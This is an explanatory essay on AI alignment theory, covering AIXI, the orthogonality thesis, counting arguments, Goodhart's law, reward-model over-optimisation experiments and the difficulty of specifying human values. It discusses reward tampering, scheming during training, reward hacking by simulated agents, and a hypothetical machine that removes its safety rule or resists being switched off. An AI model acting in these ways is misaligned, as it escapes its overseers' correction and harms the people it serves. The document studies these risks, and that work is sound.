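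The idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could describe. It then follows this rule:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | ν, π]

A policy π picks an action for every possible history of what the agent has done and observed. Each ν is a possible environment, meaning a program that gives the probability of each observation after each action. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so AIXI gives simpler environments more weight. The expression beginning with E is the average total reward the policy would earn in that environment. Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.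 Σ adds up the results for all the environments.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) presents the same rule in the form of a search through future actions and observations. The agent considers an action, averages over everything it might observe next, picks the best action for each of those cases, and continues like this to the end of its life. AIXI learns by giving less weight to environments that predict its observations badly.

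The AIXI formula arguably describes the greatest possible intelligence. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of how well an agent performs across all computable environments. A practical approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone telling it the rules.

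The goal appears only in the rewards inside the square brackets, while the rest of the formula does the predicting and planning. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AIXI has ruled out all but two environments, and that environment B takes one more bit to describe than environment A. Their weights are then two-thirds and one-third. The agent can pull one of two levers:

| | Environment A (weight 2/3) | Environment B (weight 1/3) | Expected paperclips | Expected meals |
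|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 9 paperclips, 0 meals | 3 paperclips, 3 meals | 7 | 1 |
| Right lever | 3 paperclips, 6 meals | 0 paperclips, 9 meals | 2 | 7 |

The agent pulls the left lever if it is rewarded for paperclips and the right lever if it is rewarded for meals for the hungry. Its predictions and intelligence are the same in both cases.

However, the original AIXI pursues reward, not the paperclips that earn it, so it might tamper with its reward signal like the agents that Muehlhauser and Helm excluded. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They proved that a best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future barely affect utility.

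Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Collecting at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, but never collecting gives nothing. Whichever step the agent chooses, it would have done better to wait one step longer. So even an ideal planner can't handle every conceivable goal.

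AIXI is also impossible to build. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that no computer can calculate either AIXI's choices or the measure of intelligence on which it scores highest. Its success depends, too, on the weights it starts with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a version that begins almost certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed routine, so it may never try anything else and find out that it was wrong. These problems limit what AIXI could achieve, but they don't make its planning depend on one particular goal.

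### From ideal agents to ones that people could build

Armstrong connected AIXI to the real world by imagining an AIXI-like agent given the task of designing an AI system that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal, such as making paperclips. If such a system is possible, this designer should find it. Anyone who denies the thesis has to claim that for some goals the designer would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years and vast resources.

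Armstrong's second step concerns human-level AI. This step is easy to establish for the kind of machine that MIRI described, whose programmers can swap its goal for another. Armstrong acknowledged that neural networks and human brains don't work like this, so he also pointed out that saints, serial killers and conceptual artists have different goals, though all have human-level intelligence. If developers can build human-level AI, they can probably build it with any goal that some human has had.

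People will also work hard towards goals that mean nothing to them. Someone with a gun to their head might spend all day sorting buttons, and they would be no less intelligent for it. Armstrong suggested building a similar threat into a program. One part would have survival as its goal, and another would threaten to delete the first unless it met a target. The program as a whole would then pursue the target.

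Armstrong thought the thesis looked most vulnerable at his third step, superhuman AI, because every route to superintelligence might lead to the same few goals. In reply, he quoted an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. This convergence would also have to happen even if the designers had other goals, saw the change coming and did everything they could to prevent it.

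Armstrong also made an argument similar to Yudkowsky's about connecting a question-answering system to motors. A human-level AI could consult a superintelligent question-answering system, and together they would act as a superintelligent agent with the human-level AI's goal. To rule this out, someone would have to explain why nobody could build the question-answering system.

Armstrong did not claim to have proved the thesis for systems that people could build. He found it more plausible that there are some goals superintelligent systems cannot have than that all such systems end up with the same few. He saw the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that they must work carefully to put in the goals they want.

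### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They agree that planning skill can serve any goal, but they think the argument needs a different kind of intelligence.

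They argue that the premise about control is plausible only for general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. The premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal someone else has supplied. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion does not follow.

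Müller and Cannon imagine a Go-playing program. As long as it considers only moves on the board, it is harmless however well it plays. It becomes dangerous when it realises that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program capable of these thoughts couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider the reply that it might realise this and still lack any motivation to change, but they think that would need a separate argument.

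Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent program could consider every one of these thoughts. But considering a claim is different from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is not better when it leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the program might agree that keeping the promise is better and still have no reason to keep it.

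Häggström gave a similar account of how a paperclip maximiser would reflect on its goal. Suppose it considers adopting the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one.

In exceptional cases, an AI system will agree to change its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI system captures a paperclip maximiser and tells it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

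Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each combination is possible in at least some environment. The example of a captor that punishes one particular goal refutes only the strong version.

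Häggström answers the objection that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. A planner needs to understand people to outwit them, and it can use that understanding for whatever goal it already has. Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The reply is less convincing for a system without one settled goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that this happens because people are confused about their final goals. If an AI system were similarly unsettled, reflection might change its goals too, though not necessarily for the better. Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible, which is part of what the two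 sides disagree about.

### The moral realist's objection

Greater intelligence might bring better goals if moral realism is true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones. If they are real in the same way, humans and AI systems have a decent chance of agreeing about them. A system that was a genuine moral agent would then act on them whether or not its designers wanted it to.

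Häggström answers that moral realism alone would not be enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If each of the three claims had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the combination would have only a 34% chance. The comparison with mathematics supports the claim about discovery but gives little support to the claim about motivation, because a machine can prove a theorem without having any reason to act on it.

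Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. An AI system that followed it might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes an objection that does not depend on moral realism. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it values. It therefore finds the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because the story completely separates intelligence from values. Learning and values probably are connected, but the connection doesn't favour good values. A paperclip maximiser would also learn mainly what was useful to it, so it might know a great deal about steel and very little about poetry.

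### Possible goals and likely goals

Some evidence from existing AI models seems to contradict the thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a set of tests based on science fiction, suggests that systems naturally gain common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models consistently show strong moral understanding. These findings are a reason not to assume that a superintelligent system would be unable to understand what people mean.

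This evidence is about which systems developers are likely to build, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which systems are possible. Even a thousand well-behaved models would not refute the thesis, and the thesis does not show that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom did think it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal is to promote human welfare, but that is a claim about engineering that the thesis does not imply.

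Some writers use a counting argument to claim that bad goals are likely, not just possible. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes its usual form. A superintelligent system could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to think that training will produce one of those, we should expect it not to.

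In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) objected that this reasoning gives absurd results elsewhere. They were responding to researcher Joe Carlsmith's counting argument about "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Their objection applies equally to counting arguments about goals in general.

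Neural networks trained on addition learn to add numbers they have never seen together. In one example, a network learns to add numbers of up to four digits after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every way of answering the remaining problems is wrong, so someone who simply counted the possible ways would wrongly expect the network to fail on nearly all of them.

A network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at one that got 98.5% of new examples right.

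Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments wrongly treat every possibility as equally likely. The result of a counting argument also depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If "friendly" and "unfriendly" are the only two options, a friendly AI has a 50% chance, but if every unfriendly goal is a separate option, the chance of a friendly AI is close to zero.

Several readers replied to the essay that a sensible count gives different possibilities different weights. Simple patterns correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated ones do. A count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. One reader argued that harmful goals would still greatly outnumber good ones under any reasonable weighting.

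Counting the possible bad goals doesn't show how likely an AI is to have one, because some goals may be more likely than others. Suppose there are 1,000 bad goals and one good goal. If they are all equally likely, the good goal has a chance of about 0.1%. If training makes the good goal 9,000 times as likely as each bad one, its chance is 90%. The disagreement over whether an AI would have good goals is therefore about how training affects these probabilities.

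A stronger reply is that learning a goal differs from learning to add. A wrong sum lowers the network's score, but a capable enough system could give the right answers in training while pursuing almost any goal, if it predicted that good answers would help it achieve that goal later. Good results would then be much stronger evidence of its ability than of its goal.

The critics can also point to an example. A game-playing system learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. This result is encouraging, but the system was far too simple to have been hiding another goal.

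Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to the counting argument does not justify so low a figure, because refuting one argument for danger does not show that the danger is small. But they are right that the number of possible bad goals does not show that bad goals are probable.

The orthogonality thesis means that high intelligence is no evidence of good goals, since the same planning ability can serve a good goal or a terrible one. But the thesis can't show whether a particular system's goals are good. Anyone who wants to know that has to look at how its developers made the system and what it does.

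## What strong optimisation does to an incomplete goal

A goal that includes much of what people want, unlike making paperclips, can still be dangerous if it leaves out the rest. Pursuing it weakly often helps people, but pursuing it very effectively can leave them worse off than before.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained that a system whose goal depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible.

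In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017), who then ran MIRI, quotes this remark and illustrates it with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. He imagines that the broom runs a program that assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's scoring would also subtract 10 for a flooded workshop and a million for a death. As with the spam filter, what the score leaves out matters only once the broom is powerful enough to do harm.

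### A machine that only wants farmland

Variables usually go to extremes because the system can trade them for something that counts towards its goal. Suppose that people have ten square kilometres to divide between farmland, a, and forest, b, and that they value the result at

ln(a) + ln(b)

Because of the logarithms, each extra square kilometre of farmland or forest is worth less than the one before. The land starts as 2 square kilometres of farmland and 8 of forest. A machine whose only goal is to increase the farmland then takes over.

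| Farmland (the machine's score) | Forest | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At the start, a little extra farmland is worth four times as much as the forest it replaces. When farmland and forest are both at 5, they are worth the same. When forest is down to 0.1, it is worth 99 times as much as the farmland that would replace it, but the machine keeps clearing forest because its score is still going up.

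A machine that could convert only three square kilometres would stop at the best possible division. Anyone testing it would see the score and the true value rise together at every step, and might reasonably conclude that farmland was a good measure of what people want. Given the same goal, a machine that could convert everything would eventually destroy nearly all the forest.

### The general result

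*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but physical limits prevent all of them from increasing forever. The machine has a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what its designers want, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The proxy never changes, and the machine's score on it eventually approaches the maximum possible.

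Their first result is that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its proxy score.

That might be harmless if the lowest level were tolerable. The second result gives a condition under which it isn't. Suppose that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either physically impossible or bad for people, often because of diminishing returns, as with the farmland and forest. Then the machine will push utility below any level someone names, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds however the machine optimises and whichever attributes the designers left out.

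The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, so it doesn't show how soon things get worse. The size of the loss also depends on how far the attributes missing from the proxy can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the machine pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. That is a real loss for a site that started with diverse content and a healthy community, but it is far from a catastrophe.

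Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more alarming conclusion about any fixed goal that scores outcomes, including one learned from data. They compare two robots that are equally ignorant of what people want. The first has random, untrained software controlling its joints, so it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The second is superintelligent and maximises a score that random software assigns to camera images. Its competence makes it dangerous, because it might rearrange the whole world to produce a high-scoring image.

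Under their conditions, designers could make a very capable system safe only by giving it an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. A less capable system with the same goal could still produce valuable results. These conclusions depend heavily on their assumption that nearly all the outcomes a capable system could reach are far worse than the present. They acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task the score was meant to measure, have been benign.

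### When part of the score is error

A proxy can also go wrong without leaving anything out, just by being inaccurate. Suppose that each option's score is its true value plus a random error, and that both have an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if value and error are independent and normally distributed,

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

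If the variances are equal, the expected value is half the score. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, because high scores tend to reflect both high value and favourable error. The shortfall is disappointing but not harmful, since an option that scores 8 is still worth more on average than one that scores 4.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. In this example, value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error has the same distribution in the middle column, while in the last column it exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

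| Score of at least | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error above 20 is 1 in 8,000, while the chance of a true value above 20 is less than 1 in 10^88. So an option that scores above 20 is almost certainly an ordinary option with a very large error. As the score rises, the option's expected true value approaches that of an option picked at random.

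*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results and studies a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model to earn a high score usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every output the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change.

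Heavy-tailed errors in the score can defeat this penalty. Suppose a model behaves normally 999 times in a thousand, and once in a thousand produces an output that is mistakenly scored at a million. Its average score rises by about a thousand, though its behaviour has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful than it.

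They then tested two publicly available scoring models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, so this failure was unlikely there. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Producing the best example they found in 1% of outputs would have required a large KL divergence and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they expect future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

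Light-tailed error guarantees good results only if the error is independent of the value. In one counterexample, the score is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but unreliable for mediocre ones. The errors average zero, yet the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual statement of Goodhart's law is: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four forms, which Gao and colleagues apply to AI training:

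- In the regressional form, the measure is value plus noise, and choosing high scores also selects for noise. The normal errors above are an example, and heavy-tailed errors are a much more severe one.
- In the extremal form, the measure tracks value over the normal range but not beyond it. Farmland was a good measure up to 5 and a terrible one at 9.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about this form.
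- In the causal form, the measure and the value go together only because something else produces both. Informative answers are often long, for instance, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.
- In the adversarial form, the system deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their results might stop applying once models could.

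### The over-optimisation curve

Developers of chat models often can't write down a rule for what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores as the proxy. The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

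An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has only three possible answers. The chat model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third answer is the worst but has the highest score, because it triggers a fault in the reward model. Across the model's normal answers, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.88, which anyone checking the reward model would consider excellent. Average quality under best-of-n sampling can be calculated directly:

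| Answers per question (n) | Chance of choosing the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.40 |

With four answers, the developer mostly avoids the mediocre second answer and rarely sees the bad one. With 19 or more answers, the result is worse than taking the first answer that comes.

Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in real language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning,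 and tracked the gold model's scores.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the average gold score R closely fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's faults reduce the gains. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per question, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

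Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so developers could optimise further before quality fell. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A chat model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence against the idea that a bigger model automatically exploits its proxy more, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

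One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy rated "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, it rated one about a tornado highest, and out of 30,000, one that described a pothole. The gold model rated the pothole answer higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that results for single questions are noisy, but the example also illustrates a limit of the experiment. The gold model is only a proxy for human judgement, and the experiment could not detect where the two differ.

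### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the effect of capability more directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, an insulin pump for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the agent's neural network, and scored them on a separate "true" reward.

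In one traffic task, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars, including one joining a motorway from a slip road. Agents with small networks merged the car, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop it on the slip road and never merge. The many cars on the motorway kept up their speed, so the average rose, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

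In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. Someone extrapolating from smaller agents would not have predicted it. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so a positive correlation is weak reassurance here too.

Two of the five cases depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk and count as failures only because the true reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. In the pandemic task, larger agents kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low by acting early, but lost points because early restrictions are politically unpopular. The traffic results are stronger evidence because a car that never joins the motorway is clearly undesirable.

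### Measurements since 2024

The models in both 2022 experiments were small by current standards, but researchers have since found the same effect in newer systems and with other training methods. Some developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

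Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. While K is small, more optimisation brings more improvement. Once K reaches about log M, the data have nothing more to teach, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

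Because of the logarithm, the largest achievable improvement grows slowly as data is added. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling this improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 100 comparisons to 100 million. The largest dataset in the experiment had 300,000 comparisons.

In practical tasks too, scores can rise without quality improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained models on legal reasoning and tested them on 84 new questions. After training, the answers were longer and had more citations and jargon, but they were less accurate and avoided committing to a conclusion. Training also inflated a diagnostic score built to catch this kind of failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment on software that rewrites its own instructions. One change raised the system's score for explaining its findings from 23.1%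 to 80.0% just by copying the expected wording, but the system got no better at finding defects.

These results show that over-optimisation occurs and persists in newer models. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a lawyer who gets a long, evasive answer can ignore it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine does harm that people can't escape, by using up resources they need.

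### When a faulty goal is safe enough

Some faults do no damage however strong the optimiser is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every option correctly, so maximising it also maximises true value. The rise and fall in true value that Gao and colleagues found is common but not inevitable. The same paper cites 2025 research in which, depending on the conditions, true value could keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

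A proxy with the wrong weights is usually much safer than one with a missing variable. Suppose the machine in the farmland example maximises 0.7 ln(a) + 0.3 ln(b), which gives too much weight to farmland but still counts forest. It stops at a = 7 and b = 3, where the true value is 3.04, below the best possible 3.22 but above the starting point. A more powerful machine would stop at the same place. Pan and colleagues' results fit this. As networks grew, true reward fell for only one of their four proxies with wrong weights, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. But one of the apparently harmless proxies became harmful when they trained the agent for longer.

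This makes it very valuable to include every important variable, even roughly. But it is hard to know which variables those are, since designers usually leave things out because they haven't thought of them or can't measure them.

Limits on how bad things can get also help. If a law protected one square kilometre of forest, the true value in the example could never fall below 2.20. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents their heavy-tailed failure but can cause other mistakes. For example, a share-trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

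However, limiting an optimiser's score does not limit the harm it can do. Mickey's broom can never score more than 1, but Soares argues that if it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can still raise its expected score by fetching more water in case of a leak. Later researchers have tried to design systems that deliberately limit how strongly they optimise.

Penalising a system for straying from normal behaviour works when dangerous actions are also unusual. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't improve the score at any given distance, but stopping early is useful if someone knows where the score peaks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine could hold every missing attribute constant, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy would be a real improvement. They admit this is hard to do when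 nobody has a list of the missing attributes.

The remaining option is to correct the goal as its faults appear. Someone watching the farmland machine could switch it off at 5 and 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the goal can guarantee improvement if people always choose the attributes that matter most at the time, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

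Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve gives a rough idea of how much updating helps. If developers retrain the reward model so that there are k rounds of training, each covering an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score increases by

βd log k

Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller and smaller gains. Updating the goal also only works if people can see the true value falling before the damage is permanent, and if the machine lets them make the change.

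## Why the intended goal is hard to write down

If designers could write down everything people care about, they would not need to keep correcting a machine's goal. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that nobody can do this yet. In more than two thousand years, moral philosophers have not produced a set of principles that would be safe to give a very powerful machine.

### The Golem Genie

In a thought experiment by Muehlhauser and Helm, an unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years. Someone must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe, precisely and forever. If nobody has a set ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory it hears. They named the genie after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows orders exactly, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as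 paper.

The genie's power lets it use methods nobody would expect, and its literalness makes it ignore whatever its instructions leave out. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined giving a machine with both properties various goals that sound good.

If designers want a machine to maximise pleasure, they must define pleasure exactly, and the outcome depends on their definition. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. The machine could then alter everyone's brain so that lying still on the ground feels as good as anything can. If the designers instead count any reward signal as pleasure, whether in a brain or a computer, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each turning its own signal up as high as possible. Most people would reject both outcomes, because they also care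 about what they do, who they do it with, and whether their experiences are real.

A machine told to minimise human suffering could achieve this by painlessly killing everyone, because the goal leaves out the value of being alive.

A machine told to satisfy people's desires could also harm them, though this goal sounds safer because it leaves people to decide what matters. One person's desires often contradict each other, and different people's desires conflict. If two candidates want to win the same election, the machine can't satisfy both unless it changes what they want. Because the goal leaves out the value people place on having a say in what they come to want, the machine could satisfy everyone by changing their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

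Designers might add a rule against harming humans. If the rule is separate from the goal, like a filter that blocks certain actions, the goal still gives no weight to human safety, and the rule is only an obstacle to the machine. The machine might delete the rule from its code or build another machine without it. To prevent this, the designers would have to foresee every way round the rule, and so out-think something much cleverer than they are.

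Putting the rule inside the goal removes the incentive to get round it, but brings back the problem of defining harm, which Armstrong raised with his anti-virus program. If harm means pain in the nervous system, the machine could comply by keeping everyone under anaesthetic, and they would lose everything people do while awake. A broader definition might forbid every available action, including doing nothing, because each harms somebody.

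Yudkowsky's early essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets the outcome its user specified. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre, but forgets to ask for her to be unhurt. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and its goal includes a huge penalty for any future in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. This outcome avoids the penalty because the button was never pressed, even though the designers had meant the penalty to prevent regret.

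Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail, and they invite readers to test others in the same way. The outcomes they describe also depend on a machine with overwhelming power and a goal that nobody can revise. Their method relies on readers recognising bad outcomes, so the examples are also evidence that people find this easier than writing rules to exclude them.

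### Values that are complex, fragile and partly hidden

Yudkowsky argued that human values are complex, in the sense that no short message would let a computer reproduce all the judgements a person would make. A finite message would be enough, he argued, because a brain is finite. For example, someone who wants their mother out of a fire also wants her alive and unburnt, and would rather she were slightly burnt than dead. A word like "happiness" or "safety" does not specify all these preferences.

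Muehlhauser and Helm found support for this in studies of the brain. One process values actions out of habit, based on the rewards they brought before, while another values them by predicting their results. How much a person values an object can also depend on what they are paying attention to and whether they think they own it.

Human values are complex, and Yudkowsky thought a rough description of them would not be good enough. Each of his examples removes one value and keeps the rest. Without boredom, people might spend eternity repeating a single, highly optimised experience. Without the wish for contact with reality, they might live in a pleasant simulation. Without consciousness, a civilisation might be busy and successful with nobody to enjoy it.

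The researcher Katja Grace pointed out that these are very particular ways of getting values slightly wrong, because each leaves something out entirely rather than describing it a little inaccurately. The farmland example supports her objection: the machine did far less damage when it gave forest too little weight than when it gave forest none. The argument that values are fragile is therefore much weaker about small errors than about omissions, where it is convincing, and designers may not know what they have omitted.

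People also don't reliably know their own values. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which participants pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers put the photographs face down, handed participants the one they had chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Very few participants noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had never made. One participant, who had chosen a woman who looked solemn, said "I like her smile."

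Muehlhauser and Helm compare this effect, called choice blindness, with studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed one patient the word "walk" so that only his right hemisphere processed it. He got up and walked. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had no access to the instruction, and said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

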